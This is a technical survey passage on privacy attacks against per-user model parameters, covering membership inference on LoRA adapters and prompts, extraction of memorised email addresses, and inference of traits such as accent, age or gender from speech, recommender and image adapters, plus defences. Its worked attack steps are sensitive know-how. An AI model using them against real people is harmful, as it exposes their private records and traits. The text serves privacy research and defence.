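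Failed attempts to extract something don't prove that it is absent. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had learned which email address belonged to which person, and had then trained on other text until they answered fewer such questions correctly. The attackers had the weakened model but no genuine addresses. They had it generate guesses, kept the ones it rated most probable, and trained a new adapter on those. Across six models, this raised the share of addresses they could recover by questioning the model by 6 to 21 percentage points. On one model, recovery rose from 42% to 63%. The same adapters brought no gain on a matching model that had never seen the addresses, so the extra training was not simply teaching the model to guess better.

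Questioning an adapter is not enough to certify it as safe, because a thief who holds the weights can also train them further. Recovery by this method was much weaker, however, when Li and colleagues paired people with random strings instead of email addresses, which follow patterns. Random strings are closer to passport numbers.

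## Can an attacker tell which records were used in training?

An attacker who has a parameter file labelled as Anna's can try to find out which of her records trained it. They may have a copy of a message and want to confirm that Anna sent it, or have a list of ten medications and want to know which ones she has written about.

An attacker can tell whether a record was used in training more easily from per-user parameters than from shared ones, because each record makes up a large part of one person's training data. In the film recommender with a penalty on large numbers, suppose the attacker knows that a user gave 4 to the film at (2, 0) and wants to know whether the same user also gave 1 to the film at (2, 3). The user's vector is (1.60, 0) if the first rating is the only one, and (1.52, −0.61) if both ratings are in the data, so the attacker can tell from the second number alone. One rating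 would barely change a film's vector, which depends on the ratings of thousands of people.

In practice, attackers rarely know all of a person's other records, so they have to work with probabilities.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A model's loss on a record is low when the model predicts the record well. A stock phrase such as "Thank you for your email" has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, so the loss alone is a poor guide to membership. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this by estimating what the loss on this particular record would be in each case. Against Anna's adapter, it would work like this:

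1. The attacker collects message histories from other people and adds the candidate message to half of them.
2. They train an adapter on each history, with the same base model and method that produced Anna's. These are the shadow models.
3. They measure the loss on the candidate message under every shadow model. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on the message and another from models that didn't. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
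4. They measure the loss under Anna's adapter and calculate how much more probable that value is on the first curve than on the second.

Suppose the loss averages 1.0 when the message was in the training data and 2.0 when it was not, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 in both cases. Under Anna's adapter, the loss is 1.2. The height of a bell curve falls off with the squared distance from its centre, so the ratio is:

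e^(−(1.2 − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) ÷ e^(−(1.2 − 2.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) = e^(−0.08) ÷ e^(−1.28) = e^(1.2) ≈ 3.3

The evidence favours membership by about 3.3 to 1. For a stock phrase whose loss averages 0.30 with training and 0.35 without, with a spread of 0.1, a loss of 0.30 gives a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, even though the loss is much lower.

A ratio of 3.3 doesn't make membership likely by itself. If one in a hundred of the messages the attacker is checking was in the training data, this ratio raises the chance for this message from 1% to about 3%. A loss of 0.2 would give a ratio of about 180 and a chance of about 65%.

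The main cost of the attack is the shadow models, since each one for an adapter is a full training run.

### Why the base model is a good reference

An attacker with a LoRA adapter can often skip the shadow models. The adapter works only with its base model, and the published file usually includes that model's name. If the base model is public, the attacker can subtract a record's loss under the adapter from its loss under the base model. The difference is small for a record that the base model already predicted well.

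*LoRA-Leak* compared three kinds of reference for attacks on adapters trained to classify news articles: the base model, a shadow model trained on a different news collection, and a model trained on text the target had generated. All three helped, but the base model generally helped most and was the only one that required no extra training.

However, the base model is an imperfect substitute for a shadow model. The shadow models in the likelihood-ratio attack differ mainly in whether they were trained on the candidate record. The base model was trained on none of Anna's records, so part of the difference in loss reflects the adapter's general fit to her style. Deng's private adapters improved predictions even for text they had not trained on, so a similar gain on one of Anna's emails doesn't prove that the email was in the training data.

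### Results on adapters

*LoRA-Leak* trained adapters for three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on news articles, conversations with an assistant, and medical exam questions. Each training set had 8,000 or 10,000 items. The attacker had the adapter and the base model but knew nothing about the training data or settings. The study ran fifteen attacks on 512 training records and 512 other records from the same collection.

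After three passes over the data, when the models still did well on new text, the best attack on Llama-2-7B reached AUCs of 0.765 on the news articles, 0.721 on the conversations and 0.775 on the medical questions. This attack uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and adjusts each token's score for how probable the alternatives were. Without the base model as a reference, its AUC on the medical questions was 0.689. An attack using only the plain loss reached 0.600 on the medical questions and 0.530 on the conversations, which is close to guessing. An earlier study concluded that LoRA was safe from membership attacks, but it tested only one attack.

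The results depend heavily on how long the adapter trains. After ten passes over the training data, the best AUC came close to 1.0, especially on Llama-2. *LoRA-Leak* treats three passes as the realistic case, because a sensible developer stops training when performance on new text gets worse. A system that automatically trains an adapter for each user may not check this for every user, since someone with 200 messages has few to spare for testing.

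Leakage also depends on which matrices the adapters modify. On the news articles, the best AUC was 0.755 for adapters on Llama-2's MLP matrices and 0.597 for adapters on the attention matrices that read the input. This fits the higher capacity that Tan, Du and Feng measured for MLP adapters, and it suggests that the attention-only adapters of Sui and colleagues carry less risk.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model at each training step, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95%, with little loss of performance. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values, made no difference.

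A newer attack makes better use of the same comparison with the base model. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured how much fine-tuning improves the prediction of each token. On one dataset, the average improvement was 0.393 for records in the training data and 0.331 for others. The largest improvements came from terms typical of the whole dataset, which become easier to predict in both kinds of record. A few of these terms can dominate a record's average, so the attack counts how often prediction improves and ignores by how much.

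Take two records of six tokens, with these improvements:

- In the training data: 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.2
- Not in the training data: −0.2, −0.1, 3.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3

The first record averages 0.15 and the second 0.35, so an attack that uses averages picks the wrong record. If we instead slide a two-token window along each record, the sum is positive in all five windows of the first record but only two of five in the second. The actual attack does this for ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens and averages the results.

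Over eleven datasets, the window attack had an average AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%. These results are for models with every parameter fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on LoRA, using one dataset and a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

| Training | Share of parameters trained | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
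|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.09% | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.19% | 0.634 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.38% | 0.698 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.75% | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| All parameters | 100% | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |

Smaller adapters leak less, but the last column shows that they also learn less. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is highest for the adapter that leaks least. The table therefore can't show whether LoRA is more private than full fine-tuning or simply a weaker form of training. A fair comparison would train both until they perform equally well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite recent work in which LoRA's protection did not hold up under such a comparison.

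The rates in the table are too low to be useful to an attacker with a long list of candidates. If 100 of 10,000 messages came from the training data, the attack on the rank-64 adapter would correctly flag about seven messages and wrongly flag 99. But larger or more easily trained models can be far more exposed. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that was fully fine-tuned, the attack caught 20.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the same 10,000 messages, that would mean about 21 correct flags and 10 wrong ones.

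The window attack also needs long texts. Its AUC was 0.833 for records of 512 tokens and 0.606 when Chen and colleagues cut them to 64. Many personal messages are shorter than 64 tokens, so any single message should be hard to identify as a training record.

All of these experiments used training sets of thousands of records from many sources. A personal adapter could be easier or harder to attack. It is trained on fewer records, so it may memorize each one more, but the non-members worth testing are other messages by the same person, which the adapter also predicts well.

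Training with differential privacy adds noise to limit the effect of any single record. In *LoRA-Leak*, it brought the best AUC down to between 0.51 and 0.54, even at the weak setting of epsilon 10, but training took 7 to 31 times as long and the model's error on new text rose. Chen and colleagues' attack on a fully fine-tuned model still reached an AUC of 0.751 at epsilon 8, which fell to 0.561 at epsilon 1. The difference between the two results could come from the stronger attack or from the larger number of trained parameters.

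### Results on prompts

A soft prompt has far fewer parameters than an adapter, and attacks on it have been much weaker. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for text classification with a small language model, RoBERTa-base. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack with eight shadow models. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the attack's AUC was 0.561. Training the prompt with differential privacy at epsilon 8 lowered the AUC to 0.526.

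A few records could still be badly exposed when an attack's AUC is only 0.561. For example, an attack that always detected one member in ten and did no better than chance on the rest would have an AUC of 0.55. On another of Wang and colleagues' datasets, where the AUC was 0.552, the attack caught 1.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it did not find a large group of exposed records. But the attack used only eight shadow models, which left about four losses for fitting each bell curve, and an attacker with more shadow models might do better.

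Visual prompts gave a very different result, which shows that having few parameters does not guarantee privacy. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, such as a border, that a system adds to every image before a frozen classifier sees it. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested prompts with about 70,000 numbers, or 0.08% of the parameters of one of the classifiers. On a dataset of faces labelled by age, an attack that used the classifier's confidence in the right answer decided membership with 93% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing if members and non-members were equally common.

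The main reason is probably overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Wu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on prompts that overfitted more, and that long training and small datasets made overfitting worse. Both are likely when a system trains a prompt on one person's history. Adding random noise to the finished prompt made the attack less successful, with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

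Putting the private text itself into the prompt can leak more than training on it. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, gave GPT-2 four labelled examples in each prompt and attacked the model using only the probability it gave to the correct label. They compared the prompted model with a fine-tuned model of equal accuracy, which avoids the problem in the LoRA table. On SST-2, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 13.7% of the examples in prompts and 0.2% of those used for fine-tuning. The rates for prompts are rough because each prompt had only four examples, but the gap appeared on all four datasets at that setting.

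Some assistants keep a text memory and insert parts of it into the prompt. Anyone who can query such an assistant and see its output probabilities may be able to test whether a particular note is in the current prompt. The risk does not extend to notes left out of that prompt.

### Ratings and purchases in recommenders

For recommenders, the record is usually an interaction, such as a purchase or a rating. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, gives the example of a healthcare recommender, where an attacker might learn that a patient has had treatment for HIV.

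Many attackers can see only a person's list of recommendations. An attack called MINER uses that list to infer whether a given item was in the person's data. It measures the distance from the item to each recommended item and divides each distance by log₂(rank + 1), so the distance to the seventh recommendation counts a third as much as the distance to the first. A classifier trained on a shadow recommender then uses these weighted distances to make the decision. MINER works on recommenders that use a network of facts about their items, and it performs poorly when the attacker can tolerate few false positives.

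RecLiRA applies the likelihood-ratio attack to recommenders of any design. It needs the model's confidence scores, which outsiders rarely see. According to He and colleagues, such analyses are mostly useful to developers, who can use them to find the users most at risk. An attacker who steals the user and item vectors can also compute the scores.

These attacks must distinguish items a person has interacted with from items they would only like, because both recommendations and rankings computed from a stolen vector include items the person has never tried. Popular items also appear on these lists regardless of what the person did. An attack can therefore look successful because the people in the test tend to like the items they have interacted with. A fair test needs non-members (items absent from the person's training records) that are as popular and as well matched to the person's taste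 as the members.

### Was this person's data used at all?

An attacker can ask whether a person contributed any data to shared parameters, an unnamed adapter, or one merged from several users' adapters.

An attacker can often easily tell whose data a recommender was trained on. The first such attack compares the items a person has interacted with to the items the system recommends to them. It assumes that people in the training data get items similar to their history, while everyone else gets popular items. A later attack needs no shadow model, because the attacker can see the popular items by opening an account with no history. However, the attacker must already know part of the person's history, and learns only that the system trained on it. The assumption about popular items also fails for modern recommenders that compute recommendations from recent clicks, since these can personalize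 for someone whose data was never used in training. The signal is also often weak when the system gives ten recommendations or fewer.

For language models, the attacker may not need any of the training records. An attack called user inference takes samples of a person's writing from outside the training data, such as public posts, and uses them to decide whether that person's other texts were in it. The attacker measures how much better the fine-tuned model predicts each sample than the base model does, then averages the results. If the model trained on many of Anna's emails, it should predict a new email from her slightly better than it would otherwise.

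Testing many records from one person works better than testing a single record because small signals add up. Suppose fine-tuning improves the prediction of an email by an average of 0.34 nats per token if its writer was in the training data and 0.30 if not, with a spread of 0.10 from one email to the next. With a single email, the AUC is 0.61. Averaging over 25 emails from the same writer cuts the spread to 0.02 and raises the AUC to 0.92. That figure is too optimistic because writers also differ. Some people's style is close to the typical training text, so the model improves on their emails whether or not it trained on them. If the averages for different writers have a spread of 0.04, even an unlimited number of emails can't raise the AUC above 0.76. People who contributed a lot of text, or who write in an unusual way, should be the easiest to detect.

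Merging adapters does not reliably hide what they were trained on. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each topic in a set of factual questions, such as art or history, and merged two or three of them by averaging. They used the score behind *LoRA-Leak*'s best attack, without the base model as a reference, to separate questions on the merged topics from questions on other topics. The AUC was about 0.61, whether they merged two adapters or three. For three unmerged adapters, it averaged 0.65 but ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so the difference may be due to chance.

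With Llama-3.1-8B, the merged adapters answered only about 0.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for the model with no topic adapter in a separate test. The merged adapters had therefore lost nearly all their useful knowledge but were still detectable at the same modest level. However, this experiment detects a topic, which is easier to recognize than a person, and Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues merged at most three adapters. Each person's contribution would be much smaller in an average over hundreds of users' adapters.

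## Can a person's traits be read from the parameters?

To find out someone's age or accent, an attacker doesn't need a candidate record or any of that person's data. They need data from other people whose traits they know. The usual method has three steps:

1. The attacker trains per-user parameters for each of these people, in the same way as the target system. These are shadow models, labelled by trait.
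2. They fit a classifier that takes a set of parameters and outputs the trait.
3. They apply the classifier to the stranger's parameters.

In the film recommender, suppose the attacker knows two users over sixty, with the vectors (1, −1) and (2, −2), and two under forty, with the vectors (0, 1) and (2, 3). The groups' average vectors are (1.5, −1.5) and (1, 2). The user at (2, −1) is 0.7 away from the older group's average and 3.2 away from the younger group's, so the attacker guesses that they are over sixty.

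### One sentence of speech

In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) used this nearest-average method on speech recognizers. Their attacker is the server in a federated system, which has the base model and the version adapted by a user's device, but no audio. Each adapted model comes from fine-tuning the whole base model on a single utterance.

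The models have between 95 and 300 million parameters, too many to compare directly, so the attacker summarizes each tensor (an array of weights, such as a matrix) by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For Whisper-Small, this reduces 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers. The attacker averages these summaries over the shadow models in each group, then assigns the stranger to the group whose average is nearest to the stranger's summary, after adjusting the distance for the lengths of the two vectors.

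| Trait | Speakers | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Accent: native or non-native English | 200 | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 15 | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Emotion: calm or angry | 24 | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Emotion: happy or sad | 24 | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Emotion: calm or fearful | 24 | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Gender | 200 | 64% | 63% | 46% |

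Guessing would be right about half the time on every row. The test set for gender and accent had only 50 speakers, so chance alone moves the accuracy by about 7 percentage points either way. The 64% for gender is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but the accent result is far beyond what chance could produce. The dysarthria result comes from only 15 people, 8 of whom had the disorder.

The age result is strong too, but harder to interpret. All 70 speakers were male native speakers reading the same sentence. A human listener would find it difficult to tell a 24-year-old from a 35-year-old by one sentence, yet the attack almost never failed. The weights may encode age itself, but the two groups may also have differed in something else, such as the recording equipment, and Al-Ali and colleagues report no check for this.

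### Five minutes of speech

In an earlier study, *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues (2021) found gender easy to detect. They adapted a speech recognizer with 14 million parameters to individual speakers from TED talks, using five minutes of speech each time. They then clustered the adapted models into two groups by the weights of a single layer, without using gender labels. With the fifth of the 13 layers, 96% of speakers belonged to the majority gender of their group (a purity of 0.96). Even a useless split would score 72%, because 553 of the 765 speakers were men.

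Mdhaffar and colleagues also tested whether two adapted models came from the same person. They trained a network on the weights of 926 models from other speakers to turn one layer's weights into 100 numbers that differ between voices. They compared these numbers for pairs of models, each adapted to a separate five-minute session. The equal error rate was 9.07%, meaning that at one threshold the attack rejects 9.07% of same-speaker pairs and accepts 9.07% of different-speaker pairs. Comparing the raw weights directly gave an error rate of about 48%, which is close to guessing.

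An attacker with a recording of Anna could use this to look for her among unlabelled models. They would adapt the base model to the recording and compare the result with each unlabelled model. Among the 581 speakers in the test, they would find the right model 91% of the time, but they would also accept about 53 wrong ones. Removing names from parameter files is therefore poor protection, though this attack alone only narrows the search.

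The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results for gender. Five minutes of speech contains much more information than one sentence. Mdhaffar and colleagues also used a layer's full set of weights, while Al-Ali and colleagues used four statistics per tensor, which record how much the weights vary but not which ones changed. Suppose adapting to one voice changes four weights by (+1, 0, 0, −1) and adapting to another changes them by (0, +1, −1, 0). The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the changes are identical, so a classifier given only these statistics can't tell the voices apart. Information about gender may well have been present in the weights that Al-Ali and colleagues examined but lost when they were reduced to statistics.

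### Why some traits leave larger traces

Al-Ali and colleagues instead propose that a trait leaks more when the base model saw little of it in training. Fine-tuning changes weights in proportion to the model's errors. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.95, training pushes up that word's score with a strength of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If an unfamiliar accent lowers the probability to 0.6, the push is 0.4, eight times as strong. Each accent also causes errors on particular sounds, so it should change the weights in its own way. Male and female voices are both common in the training data, so neither should cause many errors.

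Al-Ali and colleagues tested this with Wav2Vec2, which was trained on audiobooks read by native English speakers. With ten accents and only 15 training samples for each, the attack correctly identified at least 90% of the speakers of each accent. After they fine-tuned the base model on 137 recordings of other people with the same accents, the attack's accuracy was no higher than 20% for any accent.

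The extra training protected only the accents in its data, so a provider has to know in advance which groups to include. In tests on five other accents, with six training samples per accent, the attack recognized all 14 Japanese, all 14 Polish and all 14 Macedonian speakers, along with 93% of the Italians and 79% of the Germans. Everyone in this collection reads the same sentence, but these results suggest that the extra training did not protect speakers simply by teaching the model that sentence.

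This experiment is good evidence that coverage matters for accents, but other results fit this explanation less well. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages and still revealed accents more often than HuBERT, which was trained on the same audiobooks as Wav2Vec2. Age leaked from all three models, although audiobook readers include adults of many ages. The recognizer in the 2021 study was trained on 880 other TED speakers, who presumably included many men and women, and gender was still easy to detect. Broad training data may reduce the traces of a trait without removing them.

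### Gender, age and occupation from user vectors

Recommenders usually reveal traits through taste, because men and women, or the young and the old, rate some items differently.

Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, showed how a recommender could exploit this deliberately. They report that their earlier work predicted gender from film ratings with about 80% accuracy. The new attack adds a term to the usual formula, so the predicted rating is p · q plus an adjustment for how each gender tends to rate that film. The adjustments come from users who disclosed their gender.

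Suppose a system predicts from a new user's taste that they will rate a film 3, but women rate this film half a point higher than their taste predicts and men half a point lower. The prediction is then 3.5 for a woman and 2.5 for a man. If the user gives a 4, and ratings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1, the odds that the user is a woman are e^(−0.5²/2) ÷ e^(−1.5²/2) = e ≈ 2.7 to 1. A second film with the same result raises the odds to 7.4 to 1.

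New users expect a site to ask them to rate a few films, so a recommender can ask about the films whose ratings reveal the most about their traits. After ten questions, Bhagat and colleagues' attack was 3 to 20% more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and the recommendations were no worse.

An outsider who steals user vectors can use the general method if some users' traits are public. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025, *RAID*) gave an attacker the vectors of all users and the traits of 80% of them, then tested a small neural network on the remaining 20%. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each group, so always guessing the largest group scores no better than chance. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, the attack reached 70% to 75% for gender, depending on the recommender, against 50% for guessing. For three age groups it reached 57% to 62%,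 against 33%. On one collection of music listening data, it reached 62% to 68% for gender, but age did not leak. The attack needed the traits of about 40% of users to work well.

Even recommendation lists contain some of this information. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports accuracies on MovieLens-1M of 76% for gender, 47% for age (seven groups) and 21% for occupation (21 categories). About 72% of MovieLens-1M users are men, so if the test users had the same mix, the gender result is only slightly better than guessing that everyone is a man. The occupation accuracy is low, but the largest occupation accounts for about 13% of users, so the lists do seem to reveal something about people's work.

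### Directions in the weights of image adapters

An adapter that generates pictures of one person's face necessarily contains that person's visible traits, and anyone who can run it can see those traits in the pictures. The weights also have a simple geometry, so an attacker can find the traits without generating a picture.

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a collection of about 65,000 adapters, each trained on pictures of one synthetic person. Each adapter is a list of about 100,000 numbers. The researchers compressed these lists to the 1,000 directions along which the adapters vary most, and fitted a linear classifier for each of a set of labels such as gender or facial hair. A linear classifier gives every adapter a score:

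score = n · θ = n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + …

Here θ is the adapter and n is a direction in the space of weights. For example, adapters with a high score belong to people with a beard, and adapters with a low score to people without one. The researchers used n to edit faces. Adding a multiple of it to an adapter gave the person in its pictures a beard but kept them recognizable. An attacker can use the same direction to read the trait. Scoring takes only one multiplication per weight, so they could sort all the adapters on a sharing site by the person's apparent gender or age.

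Traits that often occur together are hard to separate. If most bearded people in the collection are men, the direction for beards will partly measure gender. The overlap between directions shrank as the collection grew.

Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, fitted directions on part of the same collection and measured how well each one ranked held-out adapters. Gender and eyeglasses separated best, followed closely by grey hair, while an oval face was much harder to detect. These scores are probably too high, because the full collection contains only 9,256 distinct people, with a median of six adapters each, and the split could put the same person in both the training and the test data. All the people are synthetic, and every adapter has the same base model and rank, which makes the attack easier than it would be on a sharing site.

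### Reading adapters of other kinds

Adapters from separate training runs are harder to compare because many different pairs of A and B change the model in the same way. For example, if A and B were single numbers, B = 2 and A = 3 would have the same product as B = 1 and A = 6. A classifier that takes A and B as separate inputs will treat these equivalent adapters as different.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each product BA into a standard form, its singular value decomposition, which is a list of paired input and output directions ranked by strength. For image-generator adapters trained on celebrity faces with particular features, its classifier predicted those features from the weights with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary neural network given the raw A and B.

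The same method did much worse on language-model adapters. Han and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on texts expressing particular emotions, and predicted the emotions with an AUC of only 0.61. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) examines whether an attacker can identify the subject area of a language-model adapter's training data from the adapter alone. Both studies concern the kind of text an adapter was trained on, and neither tests whether an adapter trained on one person's messages reveals that person's age or gender. The speech results suggest that it might, but the traces may be fainter because a language model's base was trained on writing by all kinds of people.

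### Hiding a trait

Deleting records doesn't remove a trait from a user's parameters. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEGO* that gender is usually not in a recommender's training data, so even a model retrained from scratch will encode it again from the ratings. Hiding a trait, which researchers call attribute unlearning, instead means changing the vectors so that no classifier can predict the trait from them.

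If the vectors of men and women have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing when it predicts a user's gender from their vector. The same holds for a classifier that uses anything computed from the vector and the shared item vectors, including the list of recommendations. The difficulty is making the distributions match while keeping the vectors useful.

RAID aims to hide users' gender during training. It first trains normally until the users' vectors reflect their tastes. It then computes a central distribution between the gender groups and, as training continues, pulls each group's vectors towards it. To preserve information about tastes, the central distribution lies closer to larger groups, so that fewer people's vectors have to move far. It must also stay spread out, since squeezing all users into one spot would erase information about their tastes as well as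 their gender.

Other, much faster methods change the vectors after training, when the ratings may no longer be available. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, report that on their largest dataset, matching the distributions after training took 49 seconds for one recommender, while retraining it with a constraint against revealing gender took nearly 40 hours.

A third approach, adversarial training, adds a simulated attacker to training and rewards the recommender when the attacker fails. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, argue that this does not guarantee protection against an attacker who uses a different classifier than the simulated one. They instead propose adding random noise to users' features and to the training objective.

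Feng and colleagues compared these approaches. The table shows the attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender on MovieLens-1M and on Last.fm-360K, which covers 130,046 music listeners. Guessing would score 50%.

| Data and recommender | No defence | Noise | Changed after training | Adversarial training | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, matrix factorization | 75% | 44% | 49% | 61% | 50% |
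| MovieLens, neural network | 75% | 73% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Last.fm, neural network | 72% | 68% | 70% | 98% | 50% |
| Last.fm, graph network | 73% | 67% | 72% | 78% | 64% |

RAID did best overall. It lowered the hit rate, the share of users whose next item appears in their recommendations, by an average of 6% across all datasets, while noise lowered it by 58%. However, RAID did not hide gender in the last row, where the attacker was still right 64% of the time. Adversarial training made the leak worse in both Last.fm rows, and in one of them the attacker could tell almost every user's gender from vectors meant to hide it.

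### Stronger attackers

A defence can look perfect against one classifier and fail against another. Li and colleagues re-ran one of their earlier methods, which makes users' vectors harder to tell apart. On MovieLens-100K, a smaller set of film ratings, it lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 66% to 50%. But XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, predicted gender from the same vectors with 99% accuracy, up from 65% without any defence.

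Li and colleagues do not explain this, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose a defence moves everyone's vector towards the same point, but women end up at 0.501 and men at 0.499. A neural network may treat these values as practically equal, but a decision tree can split at 0.5 and tell women from men every time. Any defence that treats men and women differently risks leaving a detectable difference like this.

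The second method, which matches whole distributions, worked better. On MovieLens-100K, the neural network attacker's accuracy was 45% and the XGBoost attacker's was 38%. The method was less effective elsewhere. With a graph-based recommender on MovieLens-1M, it reduced the neural network's accuracy only from 72% to 66%. Retraining with the constraint kept both attackers' accuracy between 43% and 52% on every dataset.

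With two equally common groups, protection is best when the attacker's accuracy is 50%, but Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better. An attacker whose classifier is right 38% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time. They can find out that the answers need reversing by testing the classifier on people whose gender they already know.

A defence that matches the groups too exactly may cause such results. Suppose two women have the values 1 and −1, and so do two men, so both groups average 0. To guess the gender of the woman at 1, the attacker leaves her out and computes the averages of the rest, which are −1 for women and 0 for men. She is closer to the men's average, so the attacker gets her wrong. The same happens for each of the four people, and an attacker who notices can reverse the rule and classify everyone correctly.

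Feng and colleagues tested RAID on MovieLens-1M against eight other kinds of classifier, including XGBoost. Most of the gender results were between 46% and 53%, so the defence did not depend on the attacker being a neural network. The lowest was 41%, for a support vector machine, and reversing its predictions would give 59%.

Users may want to hide several traits, and hiding them one at a time can fail. Yu and colleagues note that removing age from the vectors can bring back gender after an earlier step removed it. Their method makes a separate copy of the vectors for each trait, removes that trait from its copy, and then blends the copies with weights chosen to keep all the traits hidden. They report that it hides several traits better than existing methods on three datasets.

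Hiding each trait separately is not enough if the attacker already knows one of them. Suppose a parameter is 1 for women over sixty and for younger men, and −1 for everyone else. If half of the women and half of the men have the value 1, an attacker can't infer a user's gender from the parameter alone. But if the user's age is on their public profile, the attacker can use both to determine their gender.

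## Does keeping the parameters on the user's device prevent leakage?

If a phone trains its owner's user vector or adapter and never sends it out, neither the server nor anyone else can examine those parameters directly without access to the phone. But most systems also use everyone's data to improve the shared part of the model, and the information a phone sends for that purpose can reveal its owner's records, and sometimes the private parameters too.

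### What leaves the device

Federated learning usually trains one model for everybody. A variant with personal layers splits the model into a shared part and a private part. In each round, a device trains both parts on its owner's data but sends back only the change to the shared part.

In a neural network, the private part is usually the top few layers. In a recommender, it is the user vector, and the item vectors are shared.

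Keeping the private parameters on the device and sharing only the rest hides the private ones from direct inspection. This matters because Al-Ali and colleagues could infer a speaker's accent from weights that a device had tuned on one sentence. But the device uses the private parameters to compute updates to the shared ones. Training changes each shared parameter according to its effect on the final error, and that effect depends on the private layers or vector it is combined with.

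### From a film's update back to the ratings

Matrix factorization shows this most clearly. When a user has rated an item, the gradient (the change that reduces the error fastest) for the item's vector is, leaving aside the penalty and a constant that the server knows:

change to item vector = (actual rating − predicted rating) × user vector

The user at (2, −1) rates the film at (3, 1) a 4 and the film at (2, 3) a 3. The model predicted 5 and 1, so the errors are −1 and 2. The phone sends (−2, 1) for the first film and (4, −2) for the second. Both are multiples of (2, −1), so the server can infer the direction of the private vector, though not its length or sign.

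If the vector is s × (2, −1), the two updates imply ratings of 5s − 1/s and s + 2/s. If ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, s must be 1. The server now has the private vector, (2, −1), and both ratings, 4 and 3, although the phone sent none of them.

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* that two consecutive rounds are enough for the server to recover a user's ratings, even if they aren't whole numbers. The server knows the rule by which the phone updates its user vector, so it can write the second round's vector in terms of the first. Each rating is the same in both rounds, which leaves one equation with one unknown. The derivation assumes that the phone takes a single gradient step per round and uses the same ratings each time. A phone that takes many steps before reporting would be harder to attack this way.

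The server can identify which films a user has rated without solving any equations. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) points out that unrated films have a gradient of zero, so the films with nonzero updates are the ones the user rated. The phone can obscure this by also sending updates for films the user hasn't rated.

### A favourable test of private layers

In a neural network, an update mixes the effects of many examples and many layers, so the server can't just divide one number by another. In *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021) measured how much information still leaks. Their network recognizes activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors, and they tested it on the MotionSense (24 people) and MobiAct (58 people) datasets. Each phone shared only the network's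 two lowest layers.

In the membership attack, half of the people trained the shared layers on 80% of their data. The server sent the combined model to everyone, and each person then trained it on their remaining 20% and returned an update. The server tried to infer from each update whether that person had taken part in the earlier training. It used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on 80% of the updates and applied to the rest.

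With private layers, the attack's accuracy on MotionSense was close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Across both datasets, private layers lowered the attack's accuracy by about 15% on average compared with sharing the whole network. The network also recognized activities slightly better, and on MotionSense it reached 90% accuracy in 12 rounds instead of 100 rounds.

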